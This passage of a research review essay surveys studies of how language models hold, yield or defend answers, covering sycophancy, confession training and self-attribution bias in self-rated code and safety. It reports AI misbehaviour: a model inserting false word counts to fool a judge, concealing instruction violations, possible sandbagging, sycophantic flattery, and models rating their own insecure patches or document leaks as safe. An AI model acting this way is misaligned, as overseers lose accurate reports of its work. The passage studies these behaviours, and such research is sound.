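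These results fit poorly with a simple motive to defend one's answers. Such a motive might not operate when the answer is hidden, but Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma also overreacted when it could see its answer. After they subtracted the confidence that a visible answer adds, Gemma's confidence fell twice as far as it should have under Bayes' rule. This correction assumes that seeing the answer adds the same amount whether or not anyone disagrees. According to the table, it added 0.21 without advice and 0.39 when the adviser disagreed. The difference may not mean that Gemma defends its answer more when challenged, because its confidence without advice was probably already close to the maximum of 1 and had little room to rise.

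Post-training may cause some of the overreaction. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences teaches models to defer to others, a tendency known as *sycophancy*. They add that sycophancy alone would not explain why Gemma overreacted only to disagreement, or why it kept its answers so often when it could see them. Conditioning may also contribute. In ordinary writing, people seldom bring up a contrary opinion and invite a change of answer unless the opinion matters. When a prompt does both, a changed answer may become a likely continuation, regardless of the opinion's stated accuracy.

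### Confident answers and doubtful ones

A sensible respondent defends an answer more firmly when more confident in it. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?*, from a 2025 workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, treats this as a minimum standard. It calls a model *belief-consistent* if, on average, the model gives way no more often on answers it is confident in than on answers it doubts. A model that rarely gives way and one that often does can both meet the standard.

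Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, measured the same property in seven models. They asked questions about facts, science, school mathematics and the output of computer code, then challenged each answer, for example by telling the model it was incorrect. They sorted the answers into ten groups by the model's confidence and checked whether the share of answers the model kept rose from one group to the next. A score of 1 means the share always rose with confidence, and −1 means it always fell. The table gives averages over the four sets of questions for the models from OpenAI and Google.

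| Model | Correct answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.7% | 60.2% | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.2% | 61.1% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.7% | 27.2% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.5% | 51.8% | 0.56 |

All four kept correct answers more often than wrong ones, as did the three open-weight models. But a high consistency score did not mean a model was good at separating correct answers from wrong ones. GPT-4o mini had the highest score and kept most of its wrong answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest score of the four and dropped most of its wrong answers, though the share it kept is low partly because it kept none of the very few it gave in school mathematics. The score depends only on the order of the ten groups, so it does not show whether a model yields too much or too little.

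Changing how confidence is measured can reverse the result. Pal and colleagues measured it in two ways for the open-weight models. First, they asked the same question 100 times and counted how often the model repeated its answer. Second, they asked the model in a later turn whether its answer was true, and used the probability it gave to "true". On obscure factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.64 with the first method and −0.89 with the second. Choice-supportive bias may be one reason the scores differ, because in the second method the model judged an answer it could see and had just given.

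The wording of the challenge mattered for some models. Mistral Small kept 72.7% of its correct answers when the user asked whether it was sure and 43.1% when the user declared the answer incorrect. Llama 3.1 8B kept about 42% in both cases.

A model may also drop an answer without being persuaded by the challenge. If it gives the same answer only 40% of the time when asked afresh, then another answer in the next turn may be due to chance. This could create a link between confidence and firmness even if the challenge had no effect. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) deals with this by adding a neutral comment from the user as a comparison. The experimenters planted a verdict in the assistant's turn and defined *capitulation* as

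P(change | user disagrees) − P(change | user makes a neutral comment).

The second term can be large. At the end of the first stage of pretraining, OLMo-3 7B had an average probability of 0.46 of changing the planted verdict after a neutral comment. If, hypothetically, it had changed 60% of verdicts after an objection, the objection would account for only 14 percentage points. However, a model may drop planted verdicts more readily than its own, and this version of OLMo had not yet been through post-training. Kumaran and colleagues saw no changes to visible answers when Gemma, a far more developed model, received no advice.

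Pal and colleagues found two ways to make the models more consistent. Instructing Llama to stick to confident beliefs and be flexible about doubtful ones raised its average score on the repeated-question measure from 0.59 to 0.75. Activation steering raised Mistral's score on science questions from −0.47 to 0.46, using the difference between activations when a model kept an answer and when it changed one. If one sentence of instruction can change how firmly a model holds to its answers, any motive behind that firmness is fairly easy to redirect.

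### Uncertainty and ease of checking

More recent experiments also suggest that uncertainty makes models more likely to give up an answer. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026), models were on average 10.6 to 27.5 percentage points more likely to switch after a user's objection if they had been uncertain of the answer than if they had been certain. For Llama 3.3 70B on economics questions, the difference was 70.2 points. GPT-5.4 also switched more often when the user suggested a plausible alternative than a random one, which again suggests that it assessed the content to some extent.

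Whether a model gives up its answer depends partly on whether it can check what the user says. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) compares eight models on claims that take different amounts of work to refute. All eight almost always kept their answers on well-anchored facts, whatever form the user's pressure took. On logic puzzles, they accepted more wrong answers when refuting them required more clues. The style of pressure mattered much less. Users who just repeated a wrong claim got the models to adopt it 15.0% of the time, and fallacies and emotional appeals succeeded slightly less often.

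Persistent argument has moved models even on basic facts. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested models on five propositions that a person would normally refuse to debate. The models tested in autumn 2025 first defended their positions with evidence, but every one eventually accepted claims it had earlier rejected in terms such as "absolutely incorrect", or at least suspended judgment on them. Some gave in after arguments that their training left them with no independent grounds for knowledge. In tests of newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 resisted in all five areas.

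Their earlier result shows that a model can argue for a position over several turns and then drop it when the conversation changes direction, so a spirited defence is weak evidence of a lasting commitment. This behaviour is consistent with conditioning on the conversation, but also with a motive that gives way under enough pressure.

Reasoning seems to make models steadier. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), eight of nine reasoning models held to their answers more consistently than ordinary models did, with standardized differences of 0.12 to 0.40. Self-doubt and social conformity accounted for half of the failures. Tsui found that reasoning models are also better at correcting errors planted in their own turns. Working through the problem again would explain both results, unlike attachment to earlier answers, because it can give a model reasons to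 keep a right answer and to drop a wrong one.

In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) looked for signs of uncertainty in the models' probabilities. They asked four models to rate their agreement with 12 health claims on a seven-point scale. Four claims were clearly false (e.g. childhood vaccines cause autism), four exaggerated a real effect, and four were reasonable but too absolute (e.g. walking 10,000 steps a day brings no benefit beyond 7,500). The researchers then gave each model a counter-claim that it had generated itself, but credited it to another source. These sources ranged from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and the supposed evidence ranged from a small pilot study to a large randomized trial.

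They scored persuasion by dividing the shift towards the counter-claim by the strength of the attempt:

shift / (authority × evidence).

Authority and evidence are each rated from 1 to 4. A shift of two points scores 2 after the Reddit user's pilot study, but 2/16, or 0.125, after the World Health Organization's trial. A negative score means the model moved away from the counter-claim. Psychologists call this *backfire*, and it is the result that most resembles doubling down.

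The average scores on clearly false claims were low, from 0.024 for Qwen3.5-9B to 0.264 for Llama 3.3 70B. The models were more persuadable on the other claims, and Qi and Lerman found no consistent backfire. Their appendix describes strong backfire on the absolute claims, but they seem to have counted any fall in agreement as backfire. A model that agreed with a claim at first and then agreed less after reading a counter-claim had been persuaded.

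For the two open-weight models, the researchers could compare persuasion with internal uncertainty. In Qwen, the size of the persuasion score had a correlation of 0.18 with how far the model's stated confidence exceeded the certainty implied by its probabilities. In Llama, it had a correlation of 0.19 with how much the spread of the probabilities changed after the counter-claim. These correlations account for only 3% to 4% of the variation in the score. Each measure was also related to the score in only one model, so this uncertainty explains little about which models yield and when.

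Qi and Lerman use the term "cognitive dissonance" for the conflict between a model's earlier view and the new evidence, but they did not test for discomfort or for a drive to reduce it. The second prompt always reminded the model of its own previous assessment. The experiment had no trials in which the assessment was missing or came from someone else, so it cannot show whether authorship made the models harder to persuade.

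### Rewarding an admission separately

Models may defend answers because training has rewarded answers that look right. If so, changing the reward should change this behaviour. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes one such change, tested on a version of the reasoning model GPT-5 Thinking. The model first answers the user normally. A system message then asks for a *confession*, a report that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and notes any uncertainties. A separate judge model rewards the confession only for honesty. The reward for the answer stays the same whether the confession admits a fault or successfully denies one.

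In one example, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model failed to do this but wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence as if it had. In its confession, it wrote that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words and marked the instruction as not followed.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those where it did nothing wrong. If it had broken instructions in 40% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 11% of its violations.

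The confession judge can be fooled, so a model might learn to give convincing denials. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that confessing honestly is usually easier than deceiving the judge. Suppose a programming problem is so hard that an honest attempt passes the tests 10% of the time, while a trick that fools them works 50% of the time, so the trick earns more reward. If a denial would also fool the confession judge 50% of the time, an honest confession earns more reward as long as the judge accepts it more than 50% of the time. This should be easy, because the model can point to the trick and the judge only has to check that.

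OpenAI tested this argument by training the model with a deliberately weak judge for both its answers and its confessions. The tasks specified the length of each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting words. In its answers, the model learned to fool the judge with false word counts like those in the letter. During the same training, its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all of its failures.

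This shows that a model can make a false claim about its work without going on to make more. If the model had a strong, general motive to agree with its past words, such confessions should have been hard to train. The reward might have outweighed a weaker motive, or the training might have removed it. The role hypothesis fits this result easily, since a request for an honest report in a system message calls for a different kind of speaker than a user's request for a letter.

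The results are weaker evidence about whether reward caused the defence. Confession training removes any penalty for admitting a fault but also rewards honesty, so it could overcome a habit that came from pretraining. Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, the main change was that it admitted failing an objective instead of saying it was unsure whether it had misbehaved. Much of what the training removed was therefore hedging, which is quite different from o3's story about the MacBook. Full admissions became less common on one test, in which a model might deliberately underperform to avoid restrictions. The model often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explain why.

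Most of the remaining failures came from genuine confusion, as when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake and so could not report it, even with a reward for honesty. This agrees with Yang and Jia's finding that models rarely retract wrong answers that they internally treat as correct.

Barak and colleagues suggest that a model may give better confessions about its own answers than about another model's, because it can draw on the activations that produced them. They had not yet tested this. A test could also show that the model reports faults more readily in the other model's answers. That would be a form of self-attribution bias, in which a model judges the same work more leniently when it appears to be its own.

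## Lenient ratings of the model's own work

People who use a model to write code often ask it to check the code too. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models tend to rate the same code more favourably in the conversation where they wrote it than when someone pastes it into a new conversation. This *self-attribution bias* also affects ratings of how safe an action is. Nobody in these experiments objects to the action, so the ratings do not depend on how a model handles disagreement.

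### One action in three formats

Khullar and colleagues tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In the *baseline* format, the user starts a new conversation by showing the model an action, such as a patch (a proposed change to a program), and asking for a rating. In the *same-turn* format, the user asks for a patch and a rating of it, and the model gives both in one reply. In the *previous-turn* format, the patch is in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asks the model to rate it. The patch stays the same, so any difference in ratings must come from how the conversation presents it.

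The formats differ in the wording of the request and the position of the patch as well as in authorship, so these differences alone could explain the generous ratings. To test this, the researchers put off-policy actions in the same positions as the model's own (on-policy) actions and compared the ratings. If the format alone produced the leniency, both kinds of text should benefit equally. For code, the benefit was largest when the rater had written the patch, and often small or absent when another model had.

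### Failing patches and risky actions

In the main coding test, the models wrote patches for SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in open-source software, and rated their correctness on a ten-point scale. The projects' own tests determined which patches worked. Khullar and colleagues measured the ratings by AUROC (the same measure as the AUC used for probes), which here is the chance that a passing patch gets a higher rating than a failing one. It was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. The models therefore misordered about 1 in 100 pairs in a new conversation, and 8 to 11 in 100 when the patch appeared as their own.

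The AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so raising every patch's rating by the same amount would not lower it. Uneven increases can lower it by reversing the order. If a passing patch rises from 7 to 8 and a failing one rises from 4 to 9, the failing patch now ranks higher. Khullar and colleagues found that failing patches gained more than passing ones. The 10-point limit could explain this even if the models were not protecting their failures in particular, because a patch rated 9 can gain only one point, while a patch rated 3 can gain seven.

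The study is inconsistent about which model gave these ratings. In the text, the rater is Claude Sonnet 4, but in a caption, GPT-5 rates its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 rates GPT-5's. If the caption is right, the off-policy ratings, whose AUROC stayed at 0.99 in every format, came from a different model from the self-ratings. This doesn't affect the fall from 0.99 to 0.89, which compares one model's ratings of its own patches. That model could tell good patches from bad ones almost perfectly in a new conversation, so the fall can't be explained by the model being unable to see the faults.

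Safety ratings shifted too. In one coding test, comments in the repository led the models to write insecure code, and a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented the patch as its own. In an email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 after disclosing them itself. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

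An earlier version of the study, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reports that models rated clicking on a phishing link as 20% less risky after the experimenters forced them to click it. This fits poorly with the later form of Festinger's theory, in which a forced act should change attitudes little. The experiment did not include a freely chosen click for comparison.

The computer-use results have two weaknesses as evidence about authorship. First, the model rates a hypothetical action in the baseline but a completed one in the other formats. An email already sent without visible harm may look less risky than one not yet sent, regardless of who sends it. Second, Khullar and colleagues excluded cases in which a model refused to accept that it had taken the harmful action or substituted a safer one. The model might have judged the action most severely in those cases.

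Ratings also shifted noticeably toward leniency in the phishing scenarios, where all the actions were off-policy. Results were mixed when the models rated the harmfulness of a text about an ethical dilemma that appeared as their own. Claude 3.5 Haiku was 0.74 points more lenient on average, but seven of the ten models were harsher, including Gemma 3 27B, which was harsher by 2.42 points.

Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating the security of its code, and found no consistent change in the bias. By contrast, Tsui found that reasoning nearly eliminates the self-correction blind spot. A model can check a sum by calculating it again, but it has no such check for a risk rating, so reasoning may just produce more arguments for its first impression.

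### Confidence in an answer placed in either turn

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured a similar effect on much shorter texts. They gave four-option questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, to a smaller and a larger version of each of three open-weight models, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. They put an answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's and asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct.

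The models were more confident in an answer when it was in the assistant's turn. The average gap was 15.8 percentage points when the researchers measured confidence by the probability the model gave to the word "true", and 18.1 points when the model stated a percentage. It was 26.8 points when the model chose a phrase from "very low" to "very high", which the researchers converted to numbers. The study's headline result of up to 26% more confidence comes from this last figure, but the figure is an average, and the gap for Qwen3 30B was 46.1 points. GPT-5.2 showed gaps of 7.6 to 22.2 points.

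Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also investigated why post-trained models are badly *calibrated*, meaning that their confidence does not match how often they are right. If a model gives 80% confidence to each of 100 answers and 60 are correct, the error for that group is 0.20. The *expected calibration error* averages these errors over ten levels of confidence, weighted by the number of answers at each level. To separate the effects of post-training and the chat template, the researchers tested each model before post-training, after post-training with plain text, and after post-training with the template.

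When the researchers read confidence from the probabilities of the four answer letters, post-training added 0.131 to the average error and the template added another 0.027. Post-training was therefore the main cause of the increase, even though it made the answers more accurate. The table gives the average errors when the researchers asked for confidence explicitly.

| Version of the model | Probability of "true" | Stated percentage | Chosen phrase |
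|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| After post-training, plain text | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| After post-training, answer in the assistant's turn | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| After post-training, answer in the user's turn | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.24 |

The last row shows the remedy that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose. A programmer presents the model's answer as the user's, then asks the model for a confidence rating. This requires no retraining, and with the chosen phrases it gave a smaller error than the models had before post-training.

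Part of this improvement may come only from lower confidence. The researchers asked about all four options for each question, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong. A model that gave every option 25% would have a calibration error of zero, even though it could not tell right answers from wrong ones. The *Brier score*, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, is a stricter measure. Lower is better, and the same model would score 0.19. With the chosen phrases, the remedy improved the average Brier score from 0.43 to 0.18, which is only slightly better than that. The two Qwen3 models scored about 0.06, so for them the remedy did more than lower confidence.

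Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because the model infers that it must have had good reason to give the answer. This resembles the inference in Bem's self-perception theory. It would usually be mistaken here, because the model would not have chosen most of the answers. Sycophancy would produce the opposite gap, since a model that deferred to users would be more confident in the user's answer. The researchers also worded the prompts slightly differently, asking about "your answer" when it was in the assistant's turn and "the answer" when it was in the user's.

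These results seem to conflict with the coding tests, where putting another model's patch in the assistant's turn raised its rating only a little. The length of the text may explain the difference. An inserted patch has many words that the rater would not have chosen, while an inserted answer such as "B" gives almost no sign of who wrote it. The rater may then have to infer this mainly from whose turn the answer is in.

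### Stated and implied authorship

Khullar and colleagues also tested whether telling a model that it wrote something is enough to make its ratings more lenient. They put insecure patches in the user's message and attributed them to the rater, to another model, or to no one. A given model's average ratings in these three conditions were typically within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Placing the same patches in the assistant's turn changed the ratings much more.

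In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, by contrast, telling Gemma once that the first answer came from another model removed its tendency to keep that answer. The two studies labeled text in different places, as the table shows. The table also includes an experiment from *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), in which labels alone shifted the ratings.

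| Study | Text | Where the text was | Label | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khullar and colleagues | Insecure patch | User's turn | The rater's, another model's or none | Usually under 0.5 points out of 10 |
| Kumaran and colleagues | One-letter answer | Assistant's turn | Another model's | Bias disappeared |
| Chae and colleagues | List of story elements | Request for a rating | The rater's or another model's | 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 7 |

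The first two results are compatible if the turn an answer appears in matters more than its label. Gemma's answer was in the assistant's turn, which implied that Gemma had given it, and the label cancelled that implication. In the coding test, the patch was in the user's turn, and a sentence claiming that the rater had written it apparently did little to make the rater treat it as its own. A label may therefore be better at stopping a model from treating an answer as its own than at making it do so.

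The label in Kumaran's experiment changed more than the answer's stated author. The prompt gave the other model's accuracy as unknown and invited Gemma to change "the original answer of LLM 1", which may also have made Gemma more likely to change it.

Chae and colleagues show that a label alone can slightly change how a model rates a piece of work. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each repeatedly chose 20 story elements, such as events or characters, from a list of 200. The models then rated the selections for qualities such as originality and coherence. The researchers paired selections that a model had rated about equally without labels, and presented each one both as "your own selection" and as the work of "another language model". Ratings averaged 0.43 points higher when the selection was labeled as the model's own, and the true author made no detectable difference.

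Six of the ten models rated a selection higher than before when the label called it their own and lower when the label attributed it to another model. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their ratings, while GPT-5.5 only lowered its ratings. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) reports that the label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them whatever the text, which may reflect reputation more than ownership. Chae and colleagues avoided this effect by leaving out model names.

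Their result conflicts only partly with the coding test, because both effects are small. A shift of 0.43 is about 7% of the range of a 1-to-7 scale, and half a point is 5% of a ten-point scale. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the label raised the overall rating by only about 2% of the scale and lowered ratings of feasibility. Telling a model who wrote something therefore seems to have a small effect that depends on what the model is rating. The effect may be larger for originality, which is a matter of taste, than for the security of a patch with a definite fault.

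Stated ownership also had little effect in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (Farrag, 2026), which asked a Claude model to look for planted defects in 47 software designs. Some reviewers also received a conversation about drafting the design, which the prompt presented as their own earlier exchange. These reviewers found 87.5% of the defects visible in the document, while reviewers without the conversation found 88.4%. In *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed documents and code that Claude had written, with errors planted in them. A review in a new session was not significantly better than a single review with the full history. Both experiments are weak tests of whether a model overlooks its own mistakes, because the errors were planted.

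No study in this group tested the same text in each turn under each label. Khullar's tests with pairs of models may come close, but their description is unclear. The appendix refers to raters that had been told another model wrote the output, while the main text describes only a change of format. If the raters were told this, the label may have reduced their leniency, as it did for Gemma. The tests would then be weaker evidence that models respond to the origin of the text itself.

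### Familiar text and shared mistakes

Self-attribution bias differs from *self-preference*, in which a model chooses its own text over somebody else's. A model may prefer its own text for a good reason, that the text is better, or because it favors its own style. Self-attribution bias concerns the same text presented in two ways, so neither quality nor style can directly explain it.

One explanation of self-preference is familiarity. Researchers measure how unexpected a text is to a model by its *perplexity*. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the text's n tokens, the perplexity is

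(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. It is 2 if each token had probability 0.5, and 10 if each had probability 0.1. A model's own text usually has low perplexity, because the model picked likely tokens when writing it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that models favoured low-perplexity text whether or not they had written it. Their apparent preference for their own work could therefore be a preference for predictable text.

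A model may also approve its own faulty answer because it repeats the misunderstanding that produced it, just as a programmer who misreads a problem tends to misread it again when checking the solution. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked models whether programs would pass particular tests. When a program failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to say it would pass if GPT-5 had written the program than if an unrelated model had. The ratio is so large partly because GPT-5 made very few mistakes about other models' programs.

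Hard questions can also make a model appear to favor its own answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took cases where a model's answer was worse than a rival's and replaced it with an equally bad answer from a third model. If the judge still often chose the bad answer, it could not be because the answer was its own. In a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers an average 33.5% chance of winning, but gave other models' inferior answers a chance 7.6 points higher. Across all their tests, Roytburg and colleagues attribute about 90% of the measured self-preference to uncertainty about hard questions. Some preference remained in about half of the tests.

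Neither familiarity nor shared misunderstandings can by itself explain the results of Khullar and colleagues. A model that misunderstood a bug should still misunderstand it in a new conversation, where the patch is still its own work. Yet moving to a new conversation changed only the presentation, and the ratings there separated good patches from bad ones almost perfectly.

A more careful version of the familiarity explanation is still plausible, because perplexity depends on context. A patch that a model has just written is likely text at that point in the conversation, but the same patch may be less likely in a user's message. If a model rates text more leniently when it is predictable in context, it should be most lenient towards its own patch in the place where it wrote it, and less lenient towards another model's patch there or its own patch elsewhere. The coding tests show this pattern.

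Chae and colleagues argue against familiarity because, without labels, the models did not reliably favour their own selections once the researchers had accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge. Each model's choices were distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the right model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. But other people had written the story elements, and the researchers shuffled their order, so the experiment is a good test of whether models favour familiar choices but a poor test of whether they favour familiar wording. The effect of the labels is harder to explain by familiarity of any kind, since they changed the ratings of identical lists.

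Khullar and colleagues suggest that writing something acts as a commitment that biases later judgments, and they compare this to research on human commitment. The role hypothesis is a simpler explanation, in which a favourable rating is a likely next line for the assistant because people who have just handed in work usually think it is good. In its simplest form, this hypothesis predicts the same leniency towards any patch in the assistant's turn, but the coding tests mostly did not find this. A motive to defend earlier acts would also predict the same leniency, unless the model can tell that a patch is not its own.

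Researchers could separate recognition from ease of prediction by collecting many patches from other models and selecting those that match the rater's own in quality and in the probability the rater would have assigned to them at that point in the conversation. If the rater judged these patches as leniently as its own, ease of prediction would be enough to produce the bias, but if it were still stricter with them, the bias would depend on something else that distinguishes its own work.

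## Attitude change after writing an essay, and persistence in failing investments

Writing about a subject can change how a model judges it. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write essays for or against Vladimir Putin and then rate him. GPT-4o rated Putin more highly after praising him than after criticizing him, and the gap was wider when the researchers told it that it could choose which essay to write. They took the effect of choice as evidence of a humanlike drive towards consistency.

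### Essays for and against Putin

The first study consisted of 150 conversations with GPT-4o, held through the ChatGPT website in October 2024. In each one, GPT-4o wrote an essay of about 600 words. Fifty essays were in favour of Putin, 50 were against him, and 50 were about the normal distribution (the bell curve) as a control. The researchers then introduced what they called an unrelated task, asking GPT-4o to disregard the essay and give its "true perceptions" of Putin on four scales from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. They asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation so that no answer could affect the others.

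| Average rating of Putin | After criticizing him | After the control essay | After praising him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall leadership | 3.17 | 3.91 | 4.71 |
| Good or bad for Russia | 2.44 | 3.03 | 4.57 |
| Economic policies | 4.07 | 4.67 | 5.23 |
| Vision | 4.44 | 5.05 | 5.16 |

The researchers combined the four ratings into one score, which was higher after essays for Putin than after essays against him (d = 3.78). Compared with the control essay, praise raised the score (d = 2.16) and criticism lowered it (d = 1.80). In Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are* (2025), Lehr calls the effects "enormous" and says that 600 words do not usually change people's ratings of a public figure this much.

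These values of d make the contrast with people look larger than it is. The same difference in average scores produces a larger d when individual scores vary less. GPT-4o's leadership ratings had a spread of under half a point, which is unsurprising when one model answers the same question repeatedly. The students in the 39-laboratory replication had varied opinions about tuition fees, with a spread of about 1.8 points on a nine-point scale. Praising Putin raised GPT-4o's rating of his leadership by 13% of the scale, while arguing for higher fees moved the students by about 6%. GPT-4o therefore moved a little over twice as far, although its d for this question was seven times as large (1.83 against 0.26).

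Dissonance theory explains only some of these shifts. After the control essay, GPT-4o rated Putin as slightly bad for Russia, so criticizing him should have created little conflict with its existing view. Its rating still fell by 0.6 points after the critical essay. Under the content hypothesis, earlier text influences later text no matter who wrote it, so ratings should shift in both directions. Lehr and colleagues accept that this could explain the results of their first study, and they designed the second to test whether anything else was involved.

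### The offer of a choice

The second study had 900 conversations, 150 in each of six conditions. In half of them, the researchers repeated the first study's wording, "You can freely choose which type of essay to write." They then added that they already had a few essays on one side and needed more on the other. In the other half, they wrote "you must write a pro-Putin essay" and ended with "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin", or the equivalent for a critical essay or a control essay.

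GPT-4o was free to refuse to write the kind of essay the researchers hinted they needed, but it hardly ever did. The researchers used Claude 3.5 to check the essays. It rated the positivity of those GPT-4o had supposedly chosen at an average of 6.4 out of 7 when the hint was for praise and 1.1 when it was for criticism, with little variation. The choice was therefore nominal, as it usually is in the human experiments that the wording comes from.

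The table shows how many points higher GPT-4o rated Putin after praising him than after criticizing him.

| Question | Ordered essay | "Freely chosen" essay |
|---|---|---|
| Overall leadership | 0.98 | 1.46 |
| Good or bad for Russia | 1.53 | 2.08 |
| Economic policies | 0.94 | 1.25 |
| Vision | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On the combined score, the difference between praise and criticism was d = 3.23 when the model was ordered to write the essay and d = 4.18 when it was given a choice. Averaged over the four questions, choice widened the gap from 1.04 points to 1.39, so about three-quarters of the wider gap appeared without any choice. According to the textbook account of people, an essay written under orders should have changed attitudes little. Lehr and colleagues suggest that the influence of earlier text on later answers may explain the larger change here.

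Choice is the critical manipulation because it seems to separate the pull of the essay's tone from a drive. Six hundred words praising Putin make further praise more likely, but a sentence offering a choice adds nothing favourable about him. If only the essay's tone mattered, the offer should have made no difference. Lehr told Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT mimics human cognitive dissonance in psychological experiments, study finds*, that he expected no difference and nearly left the manipulation out of the early pilot studies because an effect seemed so unlikely.

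GPT-4o might also have written more persuasive essays when it had a choice, which could have shifted its attitude more. Claude's ratings of all 600 essays about Putin showed only small differences in positivity and clarity between the two conditions, and controlling for these ratings reduced the estimated effect of choice only from 0.56 to 0.53 standardized units. A large difference in quality is therefore unlikely, but most essays scored near the ends of both scales, so the ratings could have missed some differences. A stricter test would place the same essays after both kinds of request.

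### Orders, inferences and textbooks

Even with identical essays, an effect of choice would not require a drive. The model computes

p(rating | request, essay, question),

and the two conditions differ in the request. An essay written under orders reveals less about its writer's opinion, so a model that predicts ratings to match that opinion will give different ones in the two conditions. Bem's self-perception theory and the role hypothesis both rely on this kind of inference.

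The forceful wording of the orders seems to explain part of the effect. In a pilot study run through OpenAI's programming interface, Lehr and colleagues added a third condition in which they told GPT-4o that it had been randomly assigned to one side. This also removed the choice, but without the words "must" or "insist". The gap between praise and criticism was 1.25 standardized units after an order, 1.64 after random assignment and 2.15 after a choice, so replacing the order with a neutral assignment reduced the apparent effect of choice by 43%. In a second version, where GPT-4o first answered a question about whether it had chosen freely, the reduction was 25%. These percentages are rough because each condition had at most 20 conversations, but some effect of choice remained in both versions.

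In the second version, GPT-4o often denied having had a choice even when the researchers had offered one. If dissonance caused the effect, these denials should have weakened it, because people who do not think they acted freely should feel little dissonance. But overall, the effect was about as large as before. Lehr and colleagues consider the data from this version less meaningful because of the denials, but comparing conversations with and without a denial could show whether GPT-4o's ratings were related to whether it said it had a choice.

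Two other pilots, again with 20 conversations per condition, tested the request for "true perceptions". Choice widened the gap between praise and criticism by about 15% without the request and about 58% with it. Lehr and colleagues think that GPT-4o takes an order to praise Putin as a sign that the user admires him, and inflates its ratings to please the user. Asking for its true perceptions would reduce this flattery, mostly in the conversations with orders, and so expose the effect of choice. But the request also invites an inference about what the assistant really thinks, and a chosen essay is better evidence of that than an ordered one. Both explanations therefore predict that the request will increase the effect of choice.

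Researchers could run an experiment with observers, like the one by Calder, Ross and Insko, by showing GPT-4o the transcripts with the essays attributed to a named person and asking it to predict that person's ratings. If the predictions showed the same effect of choice, the model would not need a drive of its own to produce the effect, though it might still have one.

GPT-4o may also have learned the expected result directly. Offering a free choice and then hinting at which essay would be more useful is a standard instruction in dissonance research, and many textbooks describe the expected effect. GPT-4o's ratings match the textbook descriptions better than they match the results from the 39 laboratories, where having a choice hardly affected students' attitudes. Lehr and colleagues think their results most likely reflect a kind of mimicry and do not suggest that GPT-4o is conscious, but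 they argue that sensitivity to choice implies a reference point that works like a self. The role hypothesis allows for this in a limited sense, since a model that continues a dialogue has to keep track of who said what and why.

The pilots also show that the effect depends on the details of the experiment. It was clear for Putin's overall leadership and vision, but two separate attempts with his leadership style were inconclusive. For the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, a small first pilot showed no clear effect, but the next pilot showed one, after the researchers had GPT-4o confirm whether or not it had chosen freely. For the Egyptian president, Abdel Fattah El-Sisi, choice raised the leadership rating from 4.27 to 5.00 after praise but made no difference after criticism. Lehr and colleagues then selected the wording that had worked best and registered their plan before running the second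 study. That study is good evidence that choice has an effect with this wording, but a poor guide to how large the effect usually is.

### The dispute over authorship

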